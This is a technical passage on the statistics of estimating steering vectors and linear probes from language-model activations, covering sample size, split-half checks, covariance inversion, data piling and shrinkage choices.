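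Selecting features helps when δ is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero or nearly zero. A direction in a language model may combine thousands of coordinates, so discarding some could remove part of the signal. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, point out that a vector may be sparse only after the variables are transformed. The researcher would then have to find a suitable transformation before selecting features.

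Some contrasts in language models are too large for noise accumulation to matter. Varshney compared harmful with harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where d is 1,536. The length of δ was 33 to 61 times √τ, the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. With the study's 256 examples per class, the formula gives a cosine of at least 0.994 between δ̂ and δ. But the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and probably also differed in style and topic. More closely matched prompts would probably give a shorter δ and require more examples.

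### How quickly steering vectors converge

For each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs from a set of 500, with 25 draws per size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's mean difference and that of all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the average similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

These cosines slightly overstate the accuracy, because the reference set of 500 pairs contains the subset. Let r be the total variance of the pairwise differences divided by ‖δ‖². The expected cosine between m pairs and all 500 is then about

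√((1 + r/500) / (1 + r/m)).

Even if the classes did not differ, this cosine would be √(m/500), or 0.55 at 150 pairs. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies that r is about 24 and that the cosine with the true mean difference δ is 0.93. The cosine with δ would be about 0.95 for Braun's default of 250 pairs, but only 0.2 for a single pair.

Behaviours differ in how fast their vectors converge because they differ in r. When a behaviour's pairwise differences point in similar directions, r is small and a few pairs are enough. Braun found that such behaviours also tend to be easier to steer. For the least steerable behaviours, many differences were almost perpendicular to their average.

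The prompt format had a large effect too. In some versions, Braun put an instruction before the question, encouraging the behaviour in the positive prompt and discouraging it in the negative one. When Braun recorded activations from these prompts just before the answer, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for most behaviours. Every prompt in a class starts with the same type of instruction, so the instruction contributes a similar vector to every difference. However, faster convergence did not clearly improve steering, and no prompt format consistently outperformed the others.

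*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports how much steering vectors vary between repeated samples. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same prompt format varied enough to obscure the differences between formats. With 200 to 500 examples, the cosines between vectors from the same format exceeded 0.99. Each dataset has 1,000 questions, so two draws of 500 share at least half of their questions on average, and their vectors agree more closely than vectors from independent samples would.

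Steering results level off at similar sample sizes. *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors during training, measured how strongly a vector increased a model's expression of expertise. The score rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and changed little after that.

### The split-half check

A researcher can estimate the error in δ̂ without knowing δ by dividing the examples of each class into two random halves, computing the difference of means from each half, and taking the cosine between the two differences. Both members of a pair should go into the same half. The cosine varies from split to split, so it is best to average it over many splits; Varshney used 200.

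Each half has n/2 examples per class, so its error has covariance (4/n)Σ. The two errors are independent, and the expected cosine between the halves is

s ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + (4/n) tr Σ).

Varshney tested this formula in 11 simulated settings and on real activations at six layers. It was accurate to within 0.0015 in the simulations and 0.0008 on the real data.

Combining it with the earlier formula for the cosine gives the accuracy of the full estimate:

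cos(δ̂, δ) ≈ √(2s / (1 + s))

| Cosine between halves, s | Cosine of the full estimate with δ |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the worked case (first row), the two half-sample directions are almost perpendicular, yet each would still have an AUROC of about 0.85 on new data. A low split-half cosine is therefore a reason to doubt a direction for steering, but a probe needs a separate test on held-out examples.

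*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a direction learned from human preferences rather than computed as a difference of means. Directions fitted to two separate halves of 941 users had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out comparisons correlated at 0.92 and their accuracies differed by 0.002. Two directions can produce such similar scores if they differ mainly along dimensions where the data vary little.

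The split-half cosine also gives a scale for comparing two different directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way for the directions representing the cost of false negatives and the cost of false positives. Even if the two true directions were identical, sampling error would keep the cosine between their estimates below 1. In that case, two independent estimates that each use all n examples per class would have an expected cosine of 2s/(1 + s), which is higher than s because the full samples are larger than the halves.

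Varshney applied the check to quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The direction for refusing harmful requests had a cosine of 0.965 between the original model and a 4-bit version, while the split-half cosine within the 4-bit model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. Both versions processed the same prompts, so much of their sampling error should have cancelled, making the cosine between them higher than the split-half cosine. The lower value is good evidence that quantization changed the direction.

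### What a high split-half cosine can miss

Random halves share any confound that runs through the whole dataset, so a confounded direction can still be stable across halves. In Noël's experiments on ten models, directions built from separate halves of the items with the same pair of framings had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37, although all the framings were meant to express the same contrast between testing and ordinary use. A researcher has to vary the wording to find what the framings have in common, because adding items only makes the estimate for one wording more precise.

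A better test splits the data by the suspected confound. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. Directions for anger from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65. Directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60 across the same groups, so the anger direction was barely specific to anger. When all directions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions was due to the shared voices.

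The same approach works for topics, prompt templates or data sources, with each group assigned entirely to one half. It requires the confound to vary between groups. If every positive example contains a particular phrase and no negative example does, every split will reproduce the phrase's contribution to δ̂.

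## What goes wrong when the covariance is inverted without shrinkage

The plain discriminant, Σ̂⁻¹δ̂, contains the error in δ̂ and adds the error from inverting Σ̂. The inversion error depends on how d compares with N − 2, the largest possible rank of Σ̂. It is modest when N is many times d, and it ruins the probe when N − 2 is close to d. When N is far below d, Σ̂ has no inverse, and the result depends on what the researcher uses in its place.

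### When examples outnumber dimensions

Write ρ for the ratio d/(N − 2), and Δ for √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the separation that the discriminant reaches when δ and Σ are known exactly. For ρ below 1 and classes of equal size, the plain discriminant achieves

d′ ≈ √(1 − ρ) · Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/n).

To derive this, we first whiten the activations with the true Σ. This leaves the plain discriminant's scores unchanged, because when every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix, the effects on δ̂ and Σ̂ cancel. After whitening, the within-class covariance is the identity, the class means are a distance Δ apart, and the separation along w = Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ is w·δ / ‖w‖.

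For Gaussian data with this round covariance, the eigenvectors of Σ̂ point in random directions that are independent of δ̂, so the squared length of δ̂, about Δ² + 2d/n, is spread evenly over them on average. Dividing each component of δ̂ by its sample eigenvalue e multiplies the gap between the class scores by the average of 1/e. It multiplies the standard deviation of the score by the square root of the average of 1/e². When d and N are large, random matrix theory gives 1/(1 − ρ) for the average of 1/e and 1/(1 − ρ)³ for the average of 1/e². The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

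Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, prove an equivalent formula in the limit where d and N grow in proportion, and credit earlier derivations to Deev in 1970 and Raudys in 1972. The factor √(1 − ρ) reflects the loss from estimating the covariance, and the term 2d/n reflects the loss from estimating the means.

The table uses d = 4,096 and Δ = 5, as in the earlier worked case for the mean difference.

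| ρ | N | Sample eigenvalues when every true one is 1 | d′ with the true Σ and δ̂ | d′ with Σ̂ and δ̂ | AUROC with Σ̂ and δ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,962 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 4.96 | 4.71 | 0.9996 |
| 0.5 | 8,194 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 4.81 | 3.40 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 4,553 | 0.0026 to 3.80 | 4.67 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 4,139 | 0.000025 to 3.98 | 4.65 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The separation barely changes from row to row when the true covariance is used, so errors in Σ̂ cause nearly all of the collapse. In the worked case, where Σ was the identity, the mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 128 examples. The plain discriminant has a lower AUROC even with 4,139 examples.

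The formula contains the full dimension d, whatever the shape of Σ, whereas the mean difference's loss depends on an effective dimension that can be close to 1 even with 100 variables. Raudys draws the same contrast, noting that the error of Fisher's rule depends on the true number of variables. Uneven variances can still help the discriminant by making Δ larger. Dobriban and Wager find that, for a given length of δ and average variance, the discriminant does worst when the variance is equal in every direction.

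### How small eigenvalues cause the collapse

Sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. The largest are too large and the smallest too small because their eigenvectors point in the directions where the sample happens to vary most and least. As N − 2 falls towards d, the deviations barely span the space, and along some directions they hardly vary at all.

Inversion makes the underestimates far more harmful than the overestimates. At ρ = 0.9, the discriminant multiplies the component of δ̂ along the smallest eigenvector by about 380 and the component along the largest by 0.26, although the true variance is the same along both. The probe therefore relies mostly on directions that look almost noiseless in the training data. New activations have a variance of 1 along those directions, so the large weights add a lot of noise to the score. On average, inversion at ρ = 0.9 multiplies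 the gap between the classes by 10 and the standard deviation of the score by 32.

### Two directions that both replace the missing inverse

When d exceeds N − 2, Σ̂ has no inverse. A researcher who still wants an unshrunk discriminant can make λ in the ridge family extremely small, or use the truncated (Moore–Penrose) pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero. The two methods give perpendicular directions, although software and papers sometimes treat them as the same limit.

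In a three-dimensional example with two activations per class, the negative activations are (−2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the positive ones are (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The class means are (0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), so δ̂ = (2, 1, 1). The negative class deviates from its mean by ±2 along the first axis, and the positive class by ±1 along the second. Dividing the summed squared deviations by N, as in the earlier eight-point example, gives variances of 2, 0.5 and 0 along the three axes. The covariances are all zero.

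The ridge direction is

w_λ = (2/(2 + λ), 1/(0.5 + λ), 1/λ).

At λ = 0.01 this is about (1.00, 1.96, 100). As λ goes to zero, the third entry becomes far larger than the others, and the direction tends to (0, 0, 1). The truncated pseudo-inverse sets the third entry to zero and gives (1, 2, 0).

| Direction | w | Scores of the negatives | Scores of the positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 1, 1) | −4 and 4 | 5 and 7 |
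| Ridge family as λ → 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Truncated pseudo-inverse | (1, 2, 0) | −2 and 2 | 2 and 6 |

The same happens in any number of dimensions. As λ → 0, the ridge family tends to the part of δ̂ outside the span of the within-class deviations. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this limit is not the Fisher discriminant. The truncated pseudo-inverse uses only the part of δ̂ inside that span.

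The ridge limit is perpendicular to every training activation's deviation from its class mean, so all training activations of one class get exactly the same score. Statisticians call this data piling. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, explain that directions with complete piling exist whenever d is at least N − 1. The ridge limit is the maximal data piling direction, which is the one among them that puts the two piles furthest apart.

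Carmichael and Marron also give a formula for this direction, which multiplies δ̂ by the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance, measured around the mean of all examples. In the four-point case, that formula gives (0, 0, 1), whereas using the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance gives (1, 2, 0). When d is below N − 1, inverting either covariance gives Fisher's direction. With more dimensions, the choice of covariance can determine whether the probe uses the part of δ̂ outside the span of the deviations or the part inside it.

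New activations may not pile up even when the training activations do. In the example, the variance along the third axis is zero only because four points are too few to show any. However, *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) proves that independent test points also pile up on two values along certain ridge directions as the dimension grows without limit, under certain assumptions about the covariances.

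### Why accuracy recovers when examples are scarcer still

Suppose again that the true covariance is round, and let s = (N − 2)/d be the share of dimensions that the deviations span. Their span is randomly oriented, so it contains on average a share s of the squared length of δ̂, and the ridge limit keeps the other 1 − s. The ridge limit's separation is therefore √(1 − s) times that of the mean difference, which agrees with the limit of Dobriban and Wager's formula for a round covariance. For the truncated pseudo-inverse, averaging the inverse eigenvalues as before gives a factor of √(s(1 − s)), which is at most one half.

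The table gives the resulting AUROC, again for d = 4,096 and Δ = 5.

| N | s | Mean difference | Ridge limit | Truncated pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 1,110 | 0.27 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 3,700 | 0.90 | above 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With the ridge limit, AUROC would rise to 0.99 at about 1,100 examples, fall to near chance at about 4,100, and return to 0.99 at about 8,200, so error would peak near N = d. While N is below d, each added example improves the estimate of the means but removes one of the dimensions on which the ridge limit depends. The improvement outweighs the loss only up to about 1,100 examples. At N = 4,000, only 98 of the 4,096 dimensions remain.

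The truncated pseudo-inverse improves again below the peak because the covariance's nonzero eigenvalues are no longer close to zero. With 128 examples, the deviations are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the nonzero eigenvalues lie between about 22 and 45. Inverting them does little damage, but the span of the deviations contains only 3% of the squared length of δ̂, so the probe has little signal.

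The mean difference does best in this table because the covariance is round, so there is nothing for whitening to correct. When variances are uneven, the ridge limit can do much better than the mean difference, and far from the peak it can be a useful probe even without shrinkage. In the earlier case, ten directions hold half of the total variance, and the mean difference reaches an AUROC of only 0.56 with 64 examples per class. The sample deviations point largely along those ten directions, so the ridge limit removes about 92% of δ̂'s component along each of them. The ridge limit's AUROC is about 0.93 under a random-matrix approximation.

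### What Bickel and Levina proved

A well-known theorem is often summarised as showing that the discriminant fails in high dimensions. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, consider two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and let the dimension grow faster than the number of examples, so that d/n tends to infinity. They make three further assumptions:

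- The eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive constants.
- The separation Δ is at least some constant c.
- The class means lie in a compact set, which forces coordinates far down the list to contribute less and less.

Under these conditions, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule (its largest error over all the means and covariances that the assumptions allow) tends to one half, the error rate of random guessing.

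When d exceeds the rank of Σ̂, Bickel and Levina define Fisher's rule with the truncated pseudo-inverse. Their proof uses the case Σ = I, in which the sample eigenvectors point in random directions. The share of δ̂'s squared length that lies in their span then goes to zero, and so does the separation. This result does not apply to the ridge limit, which in the same situation keeps nearly all of δ̂ and approaches the mean difference.

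The theorem concerns a limit, but Girard (2009), in *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis*, gives a lower bound for any sample with d > N. The expected error of the truncated rule exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

(1 − √(N/d)) · Δ/(2√(2π)) · exp(−5Δ²/8).

For N = 500, d = 4,096 and Δ = 1, the excess error is at least 6.9 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable 30.9%. The bound is uninformative for well-separated classes because the exponential makes it tiny when Δ is large.

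As an alternative, Bickel and Levina study the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which divides each coordinate of δ̂ by its variance, as Fan and Fan's classifier did. The rule requires estimating only d variances, and log d only has to grow more slowly than n, but it ignores real correlations. If K is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the rule keeps at least 2√K/(1 + K) of the best possible separation, which is 57% for K = 10 and 20% for K = 100. Bickel and Levina estimate K at roughly 30 in a leukaemia gene-expression dataset. This guarantees only 35%, but the independence rule still did much better there than Fisher's rule.

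This guarantee is weak when a few directions dominate the activations. If every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, K grows in proportion to d and the guarantee disappears. It also relies on the assumption about the means, which lets Bickel and Levina estimate the means accurately by shrinkage. Without that assumption and shrinkage, noise accumulation can reduce the independence rule to guessing too, and Fan and Fan show that almost all other linear discriminants can fail in the same way.

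### When rounding errors choose the direction

The truncated pseudo-inverse behaves even worse in the kernel form of the problem, a common reformulation that describes each direction by the scores it gives to the training examples. With 500 activations of 4,096 dimensions, the kernel form takes less computation because it uses the 500 × 500 matrix of inner products between activations instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix.

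In the four-point case, the direction (1, 2, 0) gives the scores −2, 2, 2 and 6. After subtracting their average, these split into two parts:

(−4, 0, 0, 4) = (−2, −2, 2, 2) + (−2, 2, −2, 2).

The part (−2, −2, 2, 2) is constant within each class and contains the whole difference between the classes, while (−2, 2, −2, 2) contains the variation within them. *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (Qu and Pei, 2026) proves that, whatever the class sizes, the between-class matrix acts only on parts that are constant within each class, and the within-class matrix acts only on the remainder. Multiplying the between-class matrix by the truncated pseudo-inverse of the within-class matrix therefore gives the zero matrix in exact arithmetic.

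In activation space, the truncated rule returned (1, 2, 0) because δ̂ had a component along the deviations. The kernel form gives a zero matrix, and therefore no direction. A computer still returns a direction, because rounding makes the matrix's entries slightly different from zero. On Qu and Pei's training sets, the computed matrix was between 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁹ times the size of a comparable nonzero one.

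Qu found a further problem with balanced few-shot sampling, which draws exactly k labelled examples from each class. Two other variants of the kernel discriminant are meant to rank directions by eigenvalue, but equal class sizes make all those eigenvalues exactly equal. With five examples from each of 77 kinds of banking query, one variant had 308 eigenvalues, all equal to 77 to within about 10⁻¹⁰. Any set of perpendicular directions in a 308-dimensional space can then serve as the eigenvectors, and the numerical library returns an arbitrary set. Accuracy was 0.54 with that set, 0.81 when Qu ranked the tied directions from low to high variance, and 0.15 with the order reversed.

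Qu then ran the same computations with 16, 8 and 1 processor threads. The number of threads changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points for the variants with tied eigenvalues, and by up to 57 points for the kernel form of Fisher's discriminant, the variant whose matrix is exactly zero. Accuracy did not change for the versions with a ridge term. Qu also confirmed the rank limit and the tied eigenvalues on the activations of a generative language model.

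The mistake is easy to make. An early version of Qu's program included a small ridge term, and three variants gave identical accuracies. Qu took this for a fault and replaced the ridge with the truncated pseudo-inverse. The identical results were correct, because all three variants converge to the same data-piling directions as the ridge term approaches zero.

### Warning signs

Three symptoms suggest that a probe depends on an unstable inverse.

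- The training classes separate perfectly, or their scores pile up on two values. A linear direction can separate any d + 1 or fewer points in general position, whatever their labels, so shuffled labels would give the same result.
- The result changes with the software, the number of threads or an irrelevant random seed. Qu and Pei suggest a simple way to check: multiply every entry of the data by 1 plus random noise of about 10⁻¹² and repeat the analysis. Such noise is far smaller than any measurement error, but it changed the accuracy of their truncated variants and left the ridge versions unaffected.
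- Held-out accuracy drops sharply as the number of training examples approaches d. Under cross-validation, the relevant number is the size of the training folds. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso* (2009) reports this shift for the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. With five-fold cross-validation and d = 4,096, the plain discriminant would do worst at about 5,120 examples in total, where a researcher comparing N with d might not expect trouble.

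## Shrinking the covariance: which form and how much

Shrinkage mixes Σ̂ with a simpler matrix, called the target, and requires choosing both the target and its weight in the mixture. A poor choice of either can undo the benefit of whitening.

### Four forms of shrinkage

An earlier case shows how the forms differ. There are 64 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, ten directions hold half of the total variance, and the average variance τ is 1. The sample covariance has 126 nonzero eigenvalues, 10 large and 116 smaller. The table gives random-matrix approximations, averaged within each of these two groups.

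| Sample eigenvectors | Sample eigenvalue | True variance along them | Shrunk halfway to the identity target | Ten components plus a flat remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest | 221 | 189 | 111 | 221 |
| Next 116 | 16 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.46 |
| Remaining 3,970 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

The most common target is τI, which gives the ridge family. Sadeghi and Becker identify this form with the regularized discriminant analysis that Jerome Friedman proposed in 1989. With weight γ on the target, each eigenvalue e becomes (1 − γ)e + γτ, so eigenvalues above τ fall, those below τ rise, and the eigenvectors stay the same. Using this target requires no assumption about which directions vary most.

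Its weakness is that one number has to correct every eigenvalue. In the table, the result still divides the middle group by 17 times as much as the last group, although their true variances are equal. Raising λ to 100τ would nearly remove that error, but it would downweight the ten leading directions only about threefold relative to the rest, instead of several hundredfold. The damage is small here because the middle group covers only 3% of the dimensions, but it grows with the number of examples until the estimates become accurate.

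A single dominant direction causes a different problem, because it also determines τ. *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes this bias for language-model representations. Suppose one direction holds 99% of the variance and τ is again 1. The other directions then have an average variance of 0.01. Even if their variances range from 0.001 to 0.1, adding λ = τ = 1 makes them almost equal, so the estimator hardly whitens them.

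A second target keeps the diagonal of Σ̂ and sets the covariances to zero. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) uses it on language-model activations, with the formula βΣ̂ + (1 − β)diag(Σ̂). Each coordinate keeps its variance, and every covariance is multiplied by β. Setting β = 0 gives the independence rule that Bickel and Levina studied.

Diagonal shrinkage assumes individual coordinates are meaningful units. In the earlier eight-point example, the covariances are zero, so diagonal shrinkage changes nothing and keeps the best separation, 2.24. If the same points are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 2.125, so the diagonal target equals τI and halfway shrinkage reduces the separation to 1.57. The diagonal form therefore works well when a few coordinates have unusually large variances, but it has no such advantage when the large variation is spread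 over many coordinates.

The third form keeps a few leading components and treats everything else as equal. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, take the k largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from Σ̂. They then replace all the other eigenvalues, including the zeros, with their average:

σ̂² = (tr Σ̂ − sum of the k largest eigenvalues) / (d − k).

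For k = 10 and d = 4,096, this leaves about 41,000 unknowns instead of 8.4 million. In the last column of the table, it recovers the flat remainder almost exactly. Chen and Tang prove that their classifier approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, but the proof assumes a clear gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest. It also assumes that the whitened mean difference is sparse, since the classifier keeps only the largest coordinates of that difference.

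Even with correct eigenvalues, errors in the eigenvectors make the probe less accurate. In the example, each leading sample eigenvector captures about 92% of the squared length of a true one, and the probe reaches an AUROC of roughly 0.94, compared with 0.996 using the true covariance. The form fails more seriously when the eigenvalues decline gradually, because no choice of k then separates structure from noise.

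Nonlinear shrinkage also keeps the sample eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue separately. The ideal value for a sample eigenvector v̂ is the true variance along it, v̂ᵀΣv̂, shown in the third column of the table. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf estimate these values with random matrix theory. *Stochastic Block Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) uses their explicit 2020 formula as one of its comparison methods.

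*Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* (Bartz, 2016) develops a simpler method that uses cross-validation. The method computes eigenvectors from nine tenths of the data, measures the variance of the remaining tenth along each eigenvector, and averages over the ten folds. It then adjusts the averages so that they decrease in the same order as the sample eigenvalues. Leaving out one example at a time works badly because removing a single point can swap the order of two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues.

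Nonlinear shrinkage can fit high-variance and low-variance directions at the same time, but it needs enough data to estimate many corrections. It also cannot correct errors in the sample eigenvectors. It assigns the same variance to every direction with zero sample variance, even if new activations vary much more along some of these directions than others.

### Shrinkage weight and ridge strength

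Solving the earlier relation γ = λ/(λ + τ) for the ridge strength gives

λ/τ = γ/(1 − γ).

Equal steps in γ therefore explore large values of λ poorly. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises λ from 9τ to 99τ.

*Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026) shows that ridge regression on centred class labels gives a whitened mean difference. Software usually applies the ridge penalty to a sum over examples rather than an average, so a penalty of p on N examples corresponds to λ = p/N.

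*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) fits steering directions by ridge regression on 272 examples and chooses the penalty from 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. This grid would run from 0.04τ to 370τ in Llama-3.1-8B, where Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance of about 0.01. In Gemma-3-12B, where the average variance is at least 4,000, the largest penalty would be below 0.001τ, so the search would cover only directions with almost no shrinkage. A grid in multiples of τ avoids this.

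### Computing the direction from an N × N matrix

As in the kernel form, the ridge direction requires inverting only an N × N matrix. Let X be the N × d matrix whose rows are the activations minus their class means, and let m = N − 2, so that Σ̂ = XᵀX/m. The Woodbury identity for matrix inverses then gives

w_λ ∝ δ̂ − Xᵀ(λmI + XXᵀ)⁻¹Xδ̂.

Multiplying X by δ̂ gives each training deviation's score along the mean difference. Solving a linear system with the N × N matrix λmI + XXᵀ turns these scores into one coefficient per example. Multiplying Xᵀ by these coefficients gives a weighted sum of the deviations, and subtracting that sum from δ̂ gives the shrunken discriminant.

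The earlier four-point example confirms the formula. Its δ̂ is (2, 1, 1), and its deviations are (−2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its covariance uses a divisor of N, so m is 4. At λ = 0.01, the subtracted vector is (1.990, 0.980, 0), which leaves (0.010, 0.020, 1). This has the same direction as (1.00, 1.96, 100), the result from the direct formula.

For N = 500 and d = 4,096, solving the smaller system takes about 550 times less arithmetic than solving the larger one. The matrix XXᵀ does not depend on λ, so one eigendecomposition can be reused for every λ in the grid, changing only the amount added to the eigenvalues.

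The subtracted vector is a combination of training deviations, so whitening cannot reduce a source of variation that the training examples do not contain.

### What the Ledoit–Wolf formula minimises

Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 estimator chooses γ without any search. It minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, summed over all its entries. The error of the blended matrix is

(1 − γ)(Σ̂ − Σ) + γ(τI − Σ).

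The first part is sampling error and the second is the bias from a round target. Let B be the expected squared size of Σ̂ − Σ, and let A be the squared size of τI − Σ. Because sampling errors average to zero, the expected squared error is (1 − γ)²B + γ²A if τ is treated as fixed. The minimum lies at

γ = B/(A + B).

*Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the same formula in different notation. Since A and B are unknown, the estimator replaces A + B with the squared distance between Σ̂ and τI. It estimates B from how much the products xᵢxᵢᵀ differ from their average, where xᵢ is example i minus its class mean.

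If the true covariance is round, A is zero and the formula gives γ = 1, which makes the estimator the mean difference. In the example with ten leading directions, γ is about 0.25 (λ = 0.33τ) with 128 examples and about 0.04 with 1,000. The estimator shrinks less as Σ̂ becomes more accurate.

The estimate of B assumes independent examples. With several tokens from one text, or several answers to one question, γ comes out too small.

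The formula can also fail when software applies it to each class separately. With two examples in a class, the deviations are x and −x, which have the same product xxᵀ. The estimate of B is therefore zero, and the formula applies no shrinkage to a covariance of rank one. Qu avoids this by pooling the deviations from all classes before shrinking. The same concern applies to methods that split the data further, such as *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which computes a separate discriminant for each attention head and each cluster of reasoning patterns, leaving fewer examples for every covariance.

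### One covariance, two different best amounts

An accurate covariance matrix does not guarantee an accurate probe. Bartz illustrates this with two-dimensional data and five examples per class. The mean difference is much better than the discriminant when the classes differ along the direction of high variance, but the discriminant is better when they differ along the direction of low variance.

To illustrate the contrast, consider the covariance of the eight-point example, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Let δ be (4, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second. The best possible separation is then 2 in both. With five examples per class, the standard error of δ̂ is 1.26 in the first coordinate and 0.32 in the second. Suppose δ̂ is correct along δ but off by one standard error in the other coordinate. The table gives the separation d′ with the true covariance.

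| Direction | Classes differ along high variance | Classes differ along low variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| Shrinkage (λ = τ) | 2.00 | 0.91 |
| Full whitening | 1.91 | 1.91 |

In the second case, the error in δ̂ falls along the high-variance axis and adds a lot of noise to the score. The first case does not have this problem, and whitening only magnifies a small error along the other axis. Errors in the estimated covariance would add to the harm from whitening.

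The Ledoit–Wolf formula uses only the deviations around the class means, not δ̂, so it gives the same γ in both cases even though one needs full shrinkage and the other needs none. Nonlinear shrinkage does not use δ̂ either.

The squared error also gives more weight to errors in large variances. An error of 10 in a variance of 200 counts for far more than an error of 0.4 in a variance of 0.5, although the second changes the inverse more. Bartz simulated 100 variables with 200 observations and eigenvalues ranging from 0.01 to 100. Cross-validated nonlinear shrinkage was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than Ledoit–Wolf when the classes differed mainly along low-variance directions, but slightly less accurate when they differed mainly along high-variance directions.

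Changing the objective to the error of the inverse covariance does not solve the problem. In Bartz's simulations, the ideal eigenvalues for that objective changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (Lolas, 2020) instead derives shrinkage for the classification error. The solution to a simplified version of the problem combines nonlinear shrinkage with a ridge term, so the researcher still has to choose how much ridge to add. The theory also assumes that δ has independent random coordinates, so it excludes cases where δ systematically follows directions of high or low variance.

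### Choosing λ by cross-validation

Cross-validation measures how well the probe separates new examples, which is the probe's purpose, and its result depends on where δ lies. Sadeghi and Becker use 13 values of λ/τ from 0.001 to 1,000, each about 3.2 times the last, and add the plain mean difference as an endpoint. That range is a reasonable default. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the examples into folds so that each prompt pair, question or source falls entirely in one fold.
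2. For each fold, compute the class means, Σ̂ and τ from the other folds only.
3. Score the held-out fold with every direction on the grid, and average the AUROC over folds for each value of λ/τ.
4. Choose a value, then refit the direction on all the training examples using their own τ.

Grouping matters because related examples share variation. If one prompt of a pair is in the training folds and the other is held out, Σ̂ contains the effect of their shared question. Small values of λ remove that effect from the held-out prompt's score, so they look better than they would on new questions. Grouping by source is stricter and suits a probe that must work on new sources.

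Refitting the means is just as important, because a held-out example that contributes to δ̂ looks better separated than a new one would. The final AUROC must also be computed on examples that were not used to choose λ.

The main weakness of cross-validation is noise. For a true AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.07 with 10 held-out examples per class, 0.03 with 50 and 0.01 with 500. Differences between values of λ are less noisy because all the values are evaluated on the same examples, but a small sample still cannot distinguish neighbouring values. Ties are also common, and Qu breaks them by choosing the value nearest the middle of the grid.

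One can reasonably treat all shrinkage values within one standard error of the best as equivalent. Choosing the largest of them keeps the direction closest to the mean difference and relies least on the estimated covariance.

Cross-validation breaks down with very few positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some probes on a single positive example, which cannot be in both the training and held-out folds. With five positives split across five folds, each fold's AUROC is the share of negatives that score below that fold's one positive. Ledoit–Wolf or a fixed λ is more stable in these cases, though neither takes δ into account.

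Cross-validated AUROC also does not measure how well a vector steers, so a researcher who wants a steering vector has to compare values of λ by their effect on the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker choose λ by the steering effect on one held-out split and measure the gain on another.

### Estimating the covariance from unlabelled activations

The covariance can be estimated from unlabelled activations, which are easier to obtain than labelled ones. With 100,000 independent unlabelled activations in 4,096 dimensions, the earlier formula for the plain discriminant implies that errors in the covariance reduce the separation by only about 2%. The mean difference would still come from the labelled examples.

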